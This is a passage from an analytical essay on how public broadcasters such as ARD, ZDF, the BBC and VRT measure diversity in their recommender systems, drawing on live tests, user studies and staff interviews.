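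Using the metrics as limits would be safer. For example, ARD could require a click-through rate of at least 3% and choose the model with the highest coverage among those that qualify. This gives ItemKNN again, and no random list could pass. But it only works while the team is choosing among a few finished models. A system trained to maximise coverage subject to a minimum click-through rate would show Maya just enough crime drama to meet the limit and fill every remaining place with programmes nobody else had been shown yet.

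### What the editors' list can tell us

The editors' list had the worst scores for coverage and popularity bias, and the lowest playback rate. This was not a fair test of editors, because the list did not change for two weeks and so could not include new releases or reflect new events. Users also saw random parts of it, so any order the editors had intended was lost.

The coverage figure reflects almost nothing of the editors' judgement. Any fixed list has a coverage equal to its length divided by the size of the pool, so an equally long list of daring documentaries would also have scored 3.6%. Popularity bias is a more reasonable criticism, but Hauck and colleagues point out that editors choose highlights to suit a large part of the audience. Some of the programmes had probably also become popular because editors had promoted them, in which case the popularity score partly measures the editors'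 past influence. A list of feature films would be at a disadvantage on playback because people watch a larger share of a short programme than of a long one.

The random list drew only from programmes that ARD had commissioned or bought, after its rules had removed stale news and stray episodes. Random picks from the whole archive would probably have done worse with viewers.

The editors still can't dismiss the result entirely. On the unnamed German platform that de Zoeten and colleagues studied, editors' recommendations contained far more entertainment than the catalogue did. Both studies suggest that a single page that editors choose for everyone tends to favour programmes most people already like, so it is a poor standard for judging an algorithm.

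### Which way is diverse?

ItemKNN's one bad result, its low diversity, depends on whether a high score means more diversity or less. Hauck and colleagues describe the metric as a similarity but treat high scores as more diverse, presumably because they subtracted the similarity from 1.

In an earlier ARD paper, *Effects of Human-curated Content on Diversity in PSM* (2023), Hauck, Manzoor and Pagel follow the usual convention that a cosine similarity of 1 means low diversity. The 2025 scores also fit a measure of 1 minus the similarity, because random lists ought to be the most varied and they have the highest score. The 2023 study found an average similarity of about 0.22 between plot summaries, which would give a diversity of 0.78, not far from the random group's 0.71. However, the 2025 paper gives the metric's range as −1 to 1, which is the range of the similarity itself, while 1 minus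 the similarity ranges from 0 to 2.

ItemKNN's lists were probably the least diverse, by 0.01 to 0.03 compared with the other two models. If the scores were similarities, ItemKNN's lists would be the most diverse and the synergy would be complete, but random lists would be the least diverse, which is hard to believe. The paper reports no significance tests for the public value metrics. Its findings on coverage and popularity bias do not depend on how the diversity scores are read.

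The 2023 study gives another reason to give 0.03 little weight. It covered the ARD Mediathek's film page in the first week of January 2023, which had 340 films in 20 rows put together by editors, such as "Movies for the whole family". The researchers measured how alike the films in each row were, using labels from the regional broadcasters that publish the films, from ARD's editors, and from TMDB, a film database that volunteers maintain. They compared labels using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of labels two films share by the total number of different labels the two films have. For example, films labelled "crime, rivers" and "crime, cities" share one of three labels, so they score 0.33.

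| Similarity within rows | Publishers | Editors | TMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Keywords | 0.21 | 0.50 | – |

The same rows look more than twice as uniform when measured by the editors' keywords as by the publishers'. Part of this gap is expected, because editors group films they consider related, and some of it comes from careless labelling. The row of competition films from a European online festival scored 1.00 on the publishers' genres, meaning that every film had identical labels, but 0.13 on TMDB's genres. The researchers found that regional broadcasters write keywords in different ways and that some leave default values in place.

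The study's title refers to the effects of human curation on diversity, but the study included no algorithmic or random rows for comparison. It does show how much a diversity score depends on who filled in the metadata. ARD's five groups in 2025 shared the same metadata, so they can be fairly compared, but a different set of labels could easily have changed the order of the three personalised models.

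### Other live tests

Live tests of this kind are rare. Higley, Burke and colleagues built a recommender for a daily newsletter and reported in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) that most research relies on offline accuracy and that relatively few papers try to quantify diversity, novelty or serendipity. The few live tests that exist are informative because their results conflict.

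The most favourable evidence comes from Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper owned by a commercial group. It ranked most of its front page by a weighted sum of popularity, recency and past click-through rate. According to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, the newspaper added the individual reader's predicted interest as a fourth component, with a weight of 20%. It tested this on half of about 58,000 subscribers for 34 days from the end of November 2023. The click-through rate rose from 52.4% to 60.1%. The number of different articles readers saw each day rose from 142 to 245, impressions were spread more evenly over the newspaper's sections, and the average popularity of recommended articles fell by 16%.

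Click-through rate rose 14.6% with personalisation, mostly because readers saw 11.7% fewer articles. They clicked on only 1.2% more. Readers found what they wanted with less scrolling, which is a real benefit, but reading increased much less than click-through rate did. The old ranking was also a weak baseline for the public value metrics. It showed everybody roughly the same popular articles, so almost any personalisation would have broadened the selection.

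Aftenposten's measures describe its readership as a whole, so they don't show whether individual readers saw a wider range. In the Spotify experiment mentioned earlier, each person's streams became less diverse, while the streams of all users together became more so. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that the personalised podcast recommendations in that experiment raised the average number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%, and warns of an "engagement-diversity trade-off" when a firm optimises recommendations solely to drive consumption. Aftenposten may well have had the same effect on individuals, but only Spotify's researchers looked for it.

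On NU.nl, the Dutch news site, Verachtert and colleagues changed the diversity of the lists directly, and the result depended on the method:

| Method | CTR |
|---|---|
| No diversification | 11.61% |
| One article from each topic in turn | 10.74% |
| Dropping similar articles, by word counts | 11.62% |
| Dropping similar articles, by BERT embeddings | 11.91% |

If a football fan's top ten articles included four about the same match, the reader lost little when the BERT method dropped some of them. Taking topics in turn, however, gave readers sections that didn't interest them. ZDF's experience that forced variety can help viewing figures therefore seems to hold only until the repetition is gone, after which more variety replaces things the reader wanted.

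TV 2 came close to finding where that point lies. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, re-ranked film recommendations so that each user's list had the same mix of hits and obscure films as that user's history. The re-ranker looked for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × D(history, list)

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the RADio metrics also use. Here it is computed over the shares of popular, moderately popular and little-watched films. The team set λ to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on matching the mix.

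The researchers first used the standard definition of popular films, the top 20%. By that definition, most users counted as fans of popular films, and fewer than 30% of them got a different list. The team therefore lowered the threshold to 5% and then to 2.5%. It also re-ranked only the first five places instead of ten, because few people scrolled far enough to see the changes. In a third phase, the software inserted little-watched films at random, regardless of relevance.

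| Phase | CTR, usual list | CTR, re-ranked | Change | Different films shown (usual / re-ranked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% count as popular | 24.87 | 25.18 | +1.25% | 3,038 / 2,682 |
| Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.91 | 18.12 | −4.18% | 2,860 / 2,242 |
| Random little-watched films | 22.59 | 23.10 | +2.25% | 2,625 / 2,542 |

The first two differences were only marginally significant, and the phases are not strictly comparable because each ran in a different period. Still, a mild correction does not seem to have reduced clicks, while a stronger one probably did. The success of the random films is harder to interpret. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that people were curious about films they hadn't seen before. If so, the effect might wear off, but a four-week phase is too short to tell.

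The last column shows that public value metrics can also conflict with each other. Re-ranking was meant to reduce popularity bias, but users in that group saw fewer different films in all three phases. They watched more different films than the control group (2,884 against 2,545 in the first phase), although they must have found some of these elsewhere on the service, because the group watched more films than the row had shown it. ARD's ItemKNN had the best coverage of the three models but the worst diversity. Higley and colleagues tried to combine published methods for reducing bias, improving fairness and increasing diversity, but could not readily do so because the methods often had conflicting goals or tried to change the list at the same step.

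All these studies measured clicks and viewing over weeks, mostly within a single row or feed, and a gain there may be offset by a loss elsewhere. In a 2010 test at Google News, cited in *Controlled Personalization*, a better recommender raised clicks on recommended items by 30% but did not raise the home page's overall click-through rate. The results of ARD's test don't show whether people with ItemKNN watched more of ARD in total.

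### A conflict the usual metrics miss

The evidence looks less reassuring when we measure public value by the categories in the German remit. De Zoeten and colleagues reported both what the unnamed platform recommended and what people clicked on. Dividing a category's share of clicks by its share of recommendations gives a rough measure of how well its recommendations attract clicks, with 1 meaning that the two shares are equal.

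| Clicks relative to recommendations | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' recommendations | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| Personalised recommendations | 0.88 | under 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.15 |

These ratios come from rounded percentages, and some of the recommendations may never have appeared on screen, but they give a rough idea of how many clicks a broadcaster loses by meeting its remit. In the personalised lists, education got about three quarters as many clicks per place as entertainment, and information got less than a third as many. Culture did at least as well as entertainment, presumably because the algorithm showed it to people who had watched culture before.

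A recommender that learns from clicks would therefore tend to drop information content, which made up only 3% of the personalised lists. Including more of it may reduce engagement less than the ratio suggests, because news loses its value within days and the algorithm may have been recommending old items. A broadcaster could test this by reserving one place for current information on the pages of a random group of users, then comparing their viewing across the whole service, not just in that row, with that of other users.

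## Do people notice or benefit from measured diversity?

Clicks and viewing time can show how much engagement a broadcaster loses with a more diverse list, but not what viewers get from it. For a higher diversity score to serve the broadcaster's remit, viewers have to experience the list as more varied, or at least absorb something from the added items, and this has to benefit them as citizens.

### When the score matches what people see

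Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, tested whether people's perceptions of diversity match intra-list similarity, the reverse of intra-list diversity. They ran four online studies with paid crowdworkers and kept answers from the 531 who passed attention checks. Each person saw three lists of seven films or seven recipes, picked one item from each to watch or cook, and rated each list's diversity from 1 to 5.

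In two of the studies, the researchers calculated similarity from latent vectors, the numbers that a model such as ARD's ALS uses to represent each item. In the other two, they compared films by genre and recipes by the text of their ingredients and instructions. To get realistic lists, they generated recommendations for ten random users and took the lists with the lowest, middle and highest similarity.

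| Items and similarity measure | Participants | Diversity rating, least similar list | Middle list | Most similar list | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, latent vectors | 223 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Recipes, latent vectors | 195 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 | No |
| Films, genres | 55 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 3.82 | No |
| Recipes, ingredients and instructions | 58 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.46 | Yes |

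The latent vectors worked for films but not for recipes, and the descriptions worked for recipes but not for films. Jesse and colleagues concluded that each team has to validate the metric for its own service. The result for genres is surprising, because participants mentioned genre more often than anything else when explaining how they judged the films. But "not for films" may be too harsh for a study of 55 people. The gap between 4.09 and 3.82 is about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

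Even where the score worked, people reliably noticed only the most uniform list and rated the other two almost alike. They easily recognised extreme cases, giving both seven Batman films and seven muffin recipes an average of 2.37. People seem to notice monotony much more readily than degrees of variety. That fits the results at NU.nl, where dropping near-duplicates did not reduce clicks but forcing every topic into the list did. It also gives reason to doubt that ARD's viewers could have noticed the differences of 0.01 to 0.03 between its personalised models. ARD uses a different scale, so no threshold carries over, but it could find its own by showing real lists to a few hundred viewers.

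In these studies, people rated the lists about the same whether similar films appeared next to each other or spread out. Listeners in the BBC's 2018 radio experiment were annoyed when similar programmes came one after another, but they were hearing a stream and could not take in the whole selection at a glance.

Jesse and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Starke and others in which measures based on the full text of news articles came closest to people's sense of similarity, but the measures matched that sense much less well for news than for films or recipes. Text similarity also doesn't measure balance of opinion. *Does News Diversity Work Among Audiences?* reports an experiment with news about one controversial and one more moderate topic. People noticed when the viewpoints were highly diverse but not when diversity was low, and articles with a single viewpoint seemed more credible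 to readers who shared it. NPO's viewers may therefore give good marks for pluriformity to one-sided programmes that they agree with.

### Five weeks with a Swiss news app

Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, examined both perception and civic effects. They built an app that combined articles from German-language Swiss outlets across the political spectrum, including the public broadcaster's SRF Online, and hid each article's source. Participants used it for five weeks. A control group of 88 got the newest articles first, a "narrow" group of 35 got articles that matched their politics, and a "diverse" group of 28 got articles from the whole political range, with slightly more from the centre. The diverse selection followed Helberger's participatory model.

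To give every article a political position, the app first asked each user more than 20 questions on issues such as the minimum wage. It then gave each article the average position of the people who had read it for over ten seconds, counting likes triple. This avoids having software or experts judge an article's arguments, but a piece criticising the left could be labelled left-wing because left-wing people read it, unless they pressed "dislike".

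People largely read what the app offered them. The average distance between a user's position and the articles they read was 0.21 in the narrow group, 0.35 in the control group and 0.43 in the diverse group. Yet the three groups gave much the same answers when asked whether the app was impartial and covered multiple political opinions, and they found it equally useful. One likely reason is that each person saw only one version, whereas Jesse's participants could compare three lists.

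The diverse group did differ on tolerance, which the researchers measured by agreement with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views". Partial eta squared, the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was 0.097 for membership of the diverse group. Heitz and colleagues called the effect especially strong for conservatives and concluded that diverse recommendations can have a "depolarizing capacity". Their regression table allows a closer look, because it gives the effect on the five-point scale as

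effect = 1.44 − 2.57 × political position

where 0 is the conservative end of the political scale and 1 the liberal end. That is a gain of 1.44 points for the most conservative user, 0.16 for someone in the middle, and a loss of 1.12 for the most liberal. The researchers describe this as a smaller increase among liberals, but the estimate turns negative at 0.56. With only 28 people in the group, neither end is at all certain.

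The participants who remained may also have differed from those who left. The researchers recruited 265 people and kept the 151 who used the app most, so the diverse group shrank from about 53 to 28. If people who dislike opposing views lost interest early, the rest would look more tolerant without having changed. The researchers asked about tolerance only at the end, so they could not check this.

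They found no difference in political knowledge or participation. A later experiment with a narrower focus, *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023), compared 65 people who got news as published with 78 who got priority for news on small parties. People who saw more about small parties knew more about their candidates, and intensive reading about a party could change the direction of readers' attitudes to its issues. Testing knowledge of candidates makes sense because the extra articles could plausibly provide it. A public broadcaster might be less pleased with the effect on attitudes.

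### One session on one law

*It ain't easy* tested two of the RADio metrics, activation and alternative voices, with a larger sample but much less exposure. Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 715 people in the Netherlands to six versions of a news feed, which combined two levels of emotionally activating language with three levels of minority voices. According to notes on snurb.info (2024) about a conference talk by Nicolas Mattis, participants explored articles about a proposed transgender law in an experimental news app and then voted on the issue.

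The researchers measured support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome, tolerance of other groups, and political participation. After controlling for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes, they found that diversity had "at best very small effects" on any of these. The most extreme versions may also have reduced satisfaction. Meese and Herbertson quote the paper's conclusion that readers had a "limited appetite" for extreme recommenders built on critical models of democracy. Mattis suggested that positive and negative effects might have cancelled out, and that diversification might have made the articles seem lower in quality.

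It is easier to influence what people read and remember. *Nudges for news recommenders* (Mattis, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-day field experiment with a news app in the United Kingdom. Placing environmental articles prominently, which every recommender can already do, made people more likely to select, engage with and recall them. Making the articles less complex had no such effect.

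### What audiences say they want

Schneiders and Stark (2024), in *Nachrichtenvielfalt aus Publikumssicht*, a study of news diversity from the audience's point of view, surveyed 997 internet users in Germany in January and February 2023, with quotas for age, gender and education. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how much they wanted different kinds of news recommendation:

| Recommendations based on | Never use public broadcasters' news | Occasional users | Heavy users | All |
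|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, such as views new to the reader | 3.99 | 4.64 | 5.02 | 4.64 |
| Topics of wide public discussion | 3.85 | 4.62 | 5.03 | 4.62 |
| Similarity to what the reader has used | 3.83 | 4.45 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| What people with similar interests use | 3.34 | 3.79 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Diversity ranked first, but by only 0.02, and the average was not far above the scale's midpoint of 4. People were about as keen to hear about what everybody is discussing, which is closer to low fragmentation or commonality than to variety within one person's list. They also wanted articles like the ones they had already read, and a single page has limited room for each.

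Demand for diverse recommendations was weakest among people who never use public broadcasters' news, the group that a broadcaster with a duty to serve everyone most needs to reach. But when the researchers accounted for other characteristics, using this news no longer predicted demand. The strongest predictor by far was, unsurprisingly, a general liking for diversity in news, with a standardised coefficient of 0.60, against 0.14 for optimism about technology and 0.10 for interest in news.

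Respondents were much less enthusiastic about having either algorithms or editors make the recommendations. They tended to agree that newsrooms should not use personalised algorithms (4.69), but even heavy users rated recommendations by editors only 3.82. A broadcaster could therefore offer the variety people ask for and still annoy them by how it makes the selection.

Readers' stated wishes also may not predict their behaviour. The question was about perspectives they had not yet come across on the site, which sounds more attractive than an angry column by someone they disagree with. Schneiders and Stark themselves cite 2021 research by Joris and colleagues in which users preferred similar content to diverse content. Together with the Dutch experiment, this suggests an audience for moderate variety and a much smaller one for the diversity required under the critical model.

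### Why weak effects are hard to interpret

None of these studies tested a public broadcaster's own recommender. The 2022 Swiss app carried some of a public broadcaster's articles, and the German survey asked about the use of public broadcasters' news. Jesse and colleagues built their lists from public datasets of film ratings and recipes. People who have habitually used a broadcaster's app for years may respond differently from paid study participants trying something new.

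The experiments were also too small to detect modest effects. The earlier rule of thumb for group size becomes 16 / d² when d is measured in standard deviations, and adapting it for unequal groups gives these limits:

| Experiment | Groups compared | Smallest difference it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss app, 2022 | 28 and 88 | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Small parties, 2023 | 65 and 78 | 0.5 |
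| Dutch transgender law, emotional language | About 357 each | 0.2 |

The Swiss researchers could easily have missed a worthwhile gain in political knowledge. The Dutch experiment is better evidence against a large effect, but it covered only a single session.

Even the longer study exposed participants to little added diversity. They used the Swiss app for an average of 6.7 hours over five weeks, or about 11 minutes a day, and many also followed other news. The diverse group's articles were only 0.08 further from their own views than the control group's, because the control group saw the newest articles from several outlets, which are already fairly mixed.

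Attitudes may also change too slowly for such tests to detect. Suppose that balanced recommendations raise tolerance by 0.01 standard deviations a week, and that the gains add up. After five weeks the difference is 0.05, which would take 6,400 people per group to detect. After a year it is 0.52, and about 60 per group would be enough. But the gains might fade as fast as they arrive, in which case the effect would stay small. Opposing views can also harden people's positions, as Heitz and colleagues note from earlier research, so an average near zero may reflect gains for some people and losses for others.

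A broadcaster is better placed than most researchers to test whether diversity has slow benefits. ARD's two-week test already had more than enough users. If ARD kept two random groups on different recommenders for a year and surveyed a few thousand people from each at the start and the end, it could detect small changes and check who had dropped out. Without such a test, slow benefits remain a hypothesis, and too convenient an explanation for every disappointing result.

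### Diverse exposure without a change of attitude

A broadcaster can defend diverse recommendations even if they change nobody's attitudes, because its remit mostly concerns what it offers rather than what its audience thinks. An impartial broadcaster should hope that its recommendations don't affect support for a particular policy. If ZDF's recommender made viewers more favourable to the water bill, the companies would have good reason to complain. A broadcaster may, however, legitimately want to encourage tolerance and participation.

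An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose that a varied page has an effect of one standard deviation on 2% of viewers and none on the rest. The average effect is then 0.02 standard deviations, which would take 40,000 people per group to detect. Yet 2% of the ARD Mediathek's 2.7 million daily viewers is 54,000 people. The 2% is invented, so a broadcaster that relies on this argument should look for evidence that such viewers exist.

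The defence applies only to diversity that reaches people. If Maya's list scores higher because an embedding puts two films about the same water company slightly further apart, she has not been exposed to anything she would otherwise have missed. If the page is so demanding that she stops opening the app, she is exposed to less. A broadcaster could check this by asking viewers to give the best argument for the fines and the best against them. Someone who can do both has received the diversity the remit is meant to provide, whichever side they take.

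## What was lost between the remit and the metrics?

ZDF and ARD calculate how many programmes they recommend, how popular these are and how much they differ. People who build recommenders for public media usually mean more than this by diversity, and interviews with them show what the metrics leave out. Vrijenhoek and colleagues held the most detailed of these interviews between December 2022 and March 2023 for *Diversity of What?*. They spoke to six people at a Dutch broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. All three organisations were building or considering a recommender.

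### Five items out of fifteen

The researchers gave each interviewee 15 items of the kind the interviewee's organisation offers, with the title, summary and picture that a user would see. Interviewees were asked to choose a diverse set of five while thinking aloud. The researchers left "diverse" undefined and gave no details of the user, so that the interviewees' questions would reveal what they considered relevant.

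The organisations had different goals. The news organisation wanted to keep the widest possible audience well informed, and was developing a recommender to show readers important stories they had missed. It had not built diversity into its recommender, because its staff deal with diversity earlier, when they decide what to cover and who should report it. The library wanted to get more people reading, increase how much people read, and correct old biases in its collection. The broadcaster, an umbrella for smaller broadcasters that each represent a section of Dutch society, wanted viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes and to understand people unlike them.

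Vrijenhoek and colleagues sorted what their 12 interviewees considered into aspects of the item, of people and of the world. Item aspects include topic, genre, place, period, difficulty, length, quality and popularity. Human aspects, such as age, gender, ethnicity and viewpoint, can describe the user, the item's maker or anyone who appears in it. World aspects are current events and the distribution of power in society, which influence both what gets made and what people need to know. All 12 considered topic and 11 considered genre or category, which the usual metrics can already handle. Nine also considered the people an item is about.

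They used four tactics to make a selection diverse:

| Tactic | Example from the interviews | Closest metric |
|---|---|---|
| Choose items that differ from one another | A balance of entertainment and information | Intra-list diversity |
| Choose items that are varied in themselves | A political programme with guests from most major parties | None that compares items |
| Start from the user | Something from outside the user's "bubble" | Serendipity, calibration |
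| Start from the world | Parties in proportion to their share of government, or voices that rarely get a hearing | Representation, alternative voices |

One interviewee found it "really hard" to combine several aspects. Software could instantly compare all 3,003 ways to choose five items from 15, but it would need labels for every aspect, and somebody would have to decide which aspects matter most.

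A study of 12 people cannot settle that decision. Nine of them were men and 11 were white, and they were less likely to mention an aspect that the 15 items did not contain. The study is better evidence of how many things diversity means to the people turning it into software.

### Inside a programme and across a service

For one broadcaster employee, a travel series that shows the viewer several worlds was diverse on its own. A metric based on the distance between items can penalise such programmes. Suppose an engineer describes each programme on the water bill by two numbers, for the time it gives to the customers and to the companies. One film covers only the customers (1, 0) and another only the companies (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, so the distance between them is 1. Two studio debates each divide their time equally (0.5, 0.5), which makes their similarity 1 and their distance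 0. If Maya opens only one programme, a debate gives her both sides and a film gives her one, yet the pair of films gets the maximum score and the pair of debates gets the minimum. (NPO's viewer survey does ask whether a programme contained several perspectives, so its public value score covers some of this variety.)

The usual formulas also fail to capture diversity of perspective on a single topic. A library employee chose five books about LGBTQ life in different cultures and periods, and someone at the broadcaster wanted a row with many opinions on a newly prominent issue. Measured by topic, either selection would score close to zero. To reward such selections, engineers would have to measure differences in viewpoint within a topic, which requires a viewpoint label for every item. One interviewee noticed that colleagues confused this idea with personalisation, in which "diversity" means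 that different people get different recommendations. But a broadcaster could give every viewer a different list and still show each of them only one side of an argument.

Engineers who measure diversity one row at a time can miss variety across a whole service. Suppose Maya's page has a row of three crime dramas, a row of three comedies and a row of three news reports. With the genre distances used earlier, every row has a diversity of 0. Rearranging the nine programmes so that each row has one of each kind raises every row's score to 0.83, although the page still offers the same programmes.

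For *Public service algorithms* (2025), Iordache, Martin and Johnson interviewed 16 people at the BBC and the Flemish broadcaster VRT in 2024. They found that on BBC iPlayer, an algorithm alone filled only a few rows, such as "Recommended for you". In other rows, editors chose the programmes and an algorithm ordered them, and editors arranged much of the home page by hand. A diversity score for "Recommended for you" therefore leaves out most of what a viewer sees on the home page.

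*Public Service Media, Diversity and Algorithmic Recommendation* (Sørensen, 2019) reports on 25 interviews held between 2016 and 2019, mainly about nine broadcasters in eight European countries. Most interviewees thought that the full set of available programmes ensured diversity. But the range of programmes on offer is weak evidence of what audiences are exposed to, and some interviewees explained that recommenders have little room to change exposure. Recommendations usually appear at the bottom of the page or after a video, where the next episode of a series often takes priority.

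### People and the data about them

Interviewees often spoke of representing different groups in society, but the organisations had little data for measuring this. They had text, which often contained nothing about a person except a name. Software can guess ethnicity from names, but not accurately. Even with perfect labels for programmes, a recommender would need to know which groups a viewer belongs to before it could show her people like herself or people unlike her. Vrijenhoek calls predicting or processing such data about readers "undesirable at best and unlawful at worst".

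Broadcasters have therefore sometimes deliberately left personal characteristics out of their models. The BBC's lead data scientist for recommenders told Iordache and colleagues that the models used only people's past interactions with the service, and not gender, because it might make the models more biased than they already were.

Pöchhacker, Burkhardt and colleagues (2017) joined a team of developers at Bavarian Broadcasting (BR), a regional member of ARD, for *Interventionen in die Produktion algorithmischer Öffentlichkeiten*, a study of how public broadcasters can shape recommenders. They found that the developers faced similar questions. Recommendations based on gender might be accurate, but they would also reproduce stereotypes and filter out programmes that could change them. Age was more contentious. Age-appropriate recommendations might serve the remit well, and BR has to enforce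 age limits, but the developers weren't sure they could legally use age data. They discussed filtering by time of day instead, much as a television schedule does.

These are good reasons for caution, but leaving out gender does not make a recommender neutral. If men and women tend to watch different programmes, collaborative filtering will reproduce some of that difference from their viewing histories, and a broadcaster without gender data can't measure how much. Vrijenhoek suggests other approaches, such as giving communities a choice of algorithms and a say in their design.

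### Recognition or broadening

The Dutch broadcaster's two aims require opposite results on the same measure. Helping viewers recognise themselves calls for recommendations close to what they already know, while broadening their horizons calls for recommendations further from it. A single calibration target can't serve both aims, though a service could give each its own row of recommendations.

BR planned a separate "anti-recommender", with the working title *mal was anderes* ("something different for once"), in a fairly prominent place on the main page, so that the ordinary recommendations could stay accurate. The team had first considered recommending what people unlike the user were watching, but viewing was so concentrated on a few hits, above all the village soap *Dahoam is Dahoam*, that there were few distinct audiences to draw on. Choosing programmes unlike the user's usual ones instead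 risked an arbitrary selection unrelated to current debates.

VRT had less freedom, because its contract with the Flemish government for 2021 to 2025 required a recommender that broadened people's taste. It devised a taste score, which is 0 for someone who watches only one of six mostly genre-based categories and 100 for someone who spreads their viewing evenly over all six. VRT may calculate it differently, but entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, has these properties:

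score = 100 × Σ pᵢ log₂(1 / pᵢ) / log₂ 6

Here pᵢ is the share of viewing in category i. If Maya watches nine crime dramas and one documentary, she scores 18. If she watches five crime dramas and five football matches, she scores 39, and she would score the same with five documentaries instead of the football. If she switches entirely from crime to comedy, her score stays at 0 because both are fiction.

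The Flemish media regulator found that among users who had a low score when VRT relaunched its streaming service, the score doubled between September and December 2022. That may be a smaller change than it sounds, because under the formula above a fiction fan doubles her score, from 5.5 to 11, by watching something else one time in 20 instead of one in 50. Some low scorers had probably watched only a few programmes at first, and their scores would tend to rise anyway. The regulator also noted that editors' manual selections had contributed. The figures are encouraging, but without a control group they don't show how much of the increase the algorithm caused.

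The BBC had no such obligation. Its chief product officer told Iordache and colleagues that the recommender should first find out what people like, so that the BBC proves its worth to them, and only then widen their viewing. The officer described a public service algorithm as a "trade-off between growth and breadth". Interviewees justified growth by the duty to serve everyone, but that duty is then measured by usage, which can rise because people the BBC already serves well are watching more.

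### Quality, importance and what nobody made

Under VRT's system, a programme about how sport brings a community together had the same value as a football match. VRT's director of connection, whose department runs the streaming service, thought the community programme should score higher. That would require staff to rank programmes by public value, which the six categories don't do.

Staff at the Dutch library also disagreed about quality. Some were content for people to read only comics and manga, while others wanted to push them towards more literary books. The news organisation had a firmer view. One interviewee knew that a sensational article among the 15 would get more clicks than a serious one, but said that "the journalistic selection we make takes precedence". Coverage, list diversity and popularity bias measure none of this judgement, which is why a random list could score best on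 all three in the ARD test by Hauck and colleagues.

The metrics also don't measure what is missing from the catalogue. If a region has 10% of the population but only ten of the 1,000 programmes in a catalogue, a recommender that gives the region 1% of its recommendations matches the catalogue. To give it 10%, the recommender would have to show each of those ten programmes about 11 times as often as any other, and viewers in the region would soon have seen them all. The remedy is to make more programmes, and the Dutch broadcaster can ask its member organisations for one if it thinks a perspective is missing. Measuring the gap would be more useful to the people who commission programmes than to the engineers.

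### Why these parts disappeared

Teams usually measure what someone has already recorded. At BR, the list of genres had grown out of the habits of individual newsrooms. It had separate entries for discussions, pub discussions, talk shows and talk rounds, and the team debated whether to distinguish Bavarian farces from other farces. A content-based recommender would turn that distinction into a separate audience for each kind of farce. The distinction would also change the diversity score, because two farces are at distance 0 if they share a label and 0.5 if they don't. BR could therefore make its lists look more varied by splitting a genre.

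Sørensen found other weaknesses in the labels. Many editorial assistants may copy a description from one episode to the next. One broadcaster used a rule that offered two other genres after a viewer had watched two items of the same genre. An interviewee called this "simplistic" because a change of genre may not bring real variety. Language models could supply some of the missing labels. Vrijenhoek thinks this is worth careful study but warns that the models can spread stereotypes, and staff would still have to tell them what to look for.

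Staff often can't do so, because diversity is an essentially contested concept, meaning that people will go on disputing its definition however well informed they are. Most of Sørensen's broadcasters had no official definition, which was partly an advantage. Politicians, professionals and audiences understand diversity differently, and editors could move between these views without open conflict as long as nobody wrote a definition down. Proposing a formula removes that protection. Senior managers showed little interest in the recommenders' performance figures and paid far more attention to those for broadcasting.

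Editors and engineers also lack a shared vocabulary. *Recommenders with values*, by the BBC's recommendations team, explains that editors understand public service values and data scientists understand recommenders, so the two groups need a common language for objectives. The BBC's lead data scientist made a similar point about the editorial guidelines, and some colleagues in the product group thought editors slowed them down. VRT's staff also said they understood public value in different ways, and the streaming team included someone whose job was to oversee it.

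Jockum Hildén interviewed ten people at public broadcasters across Europe for *The Public Service Approach to Recommender Systems* (2022) and found that data scientists were nonetheless highly aware of how recommendations affect what people watch and designed their services accordingly.

Editorial rules also preserve some of what the metrics leave out. The BBC's editors use them to keep programmes about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of recommendations unless they are very relevant. Such rules build the duty to protect audiences, and perhaps part of the duty of impartiality, into the software. But they don't produce a score for comparing two recommenders, so a version that serves these duties better has no advantage when teams choose between versions by clicks.

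### The workshops at Ekstra Bladet

Vrijenhoek's thesis describes an attempt to give editors and engineers at the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet a common language. Several of those who took part had never talked to colleagues from the other department. The tabloid is commercial, but it had unusually long experience with recommenders and was willing to let researchers in. Between seven and ten editorial, technical, business and strategy staff attended each of four two-hour workshops, where they discussed the tabloid's mission, decided what its recommenders should achieve and designed metrics to check this. The researchers then programmed the metrics using the tabloid's public dataset, and the staff examined the results.

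The data again determined much of what the researchers could calculate:

| Metric | What the staff wanted | What the researchers calculated | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsworthiness | Journalistically important stories at the top | Share of "hard" news, such as politics and war | Are weather and crime hard news? |
| Niche interests | Stories that reach a small, keen readership | Share of articles in the least-viewed quarter | An article may have few readers because it is bad |
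| Surprise | Unfamiliar topics that the reader would still like | Distance from the topics the reader has read | Nothing indicates whether the reader would like them |
| Valuable content | The paper's own stories, ahead of agency copy | Share of articles behind the paywall | A paywall is only a rough sign of who wrote the story |

The researchers had deliberately kept some of these versions crude to provoke discussion. The staff rejected hard news as a measure of newsworthiness, although they had proposed it in the previous session. They now thought an article was newsworthy if its topic mattered at that moment. This definition also relied on an undefined idea, because the topics that matter change. Drones, for example, had long been a niche interest but became breaking news when people spotted Russian drones over Copenhagen.

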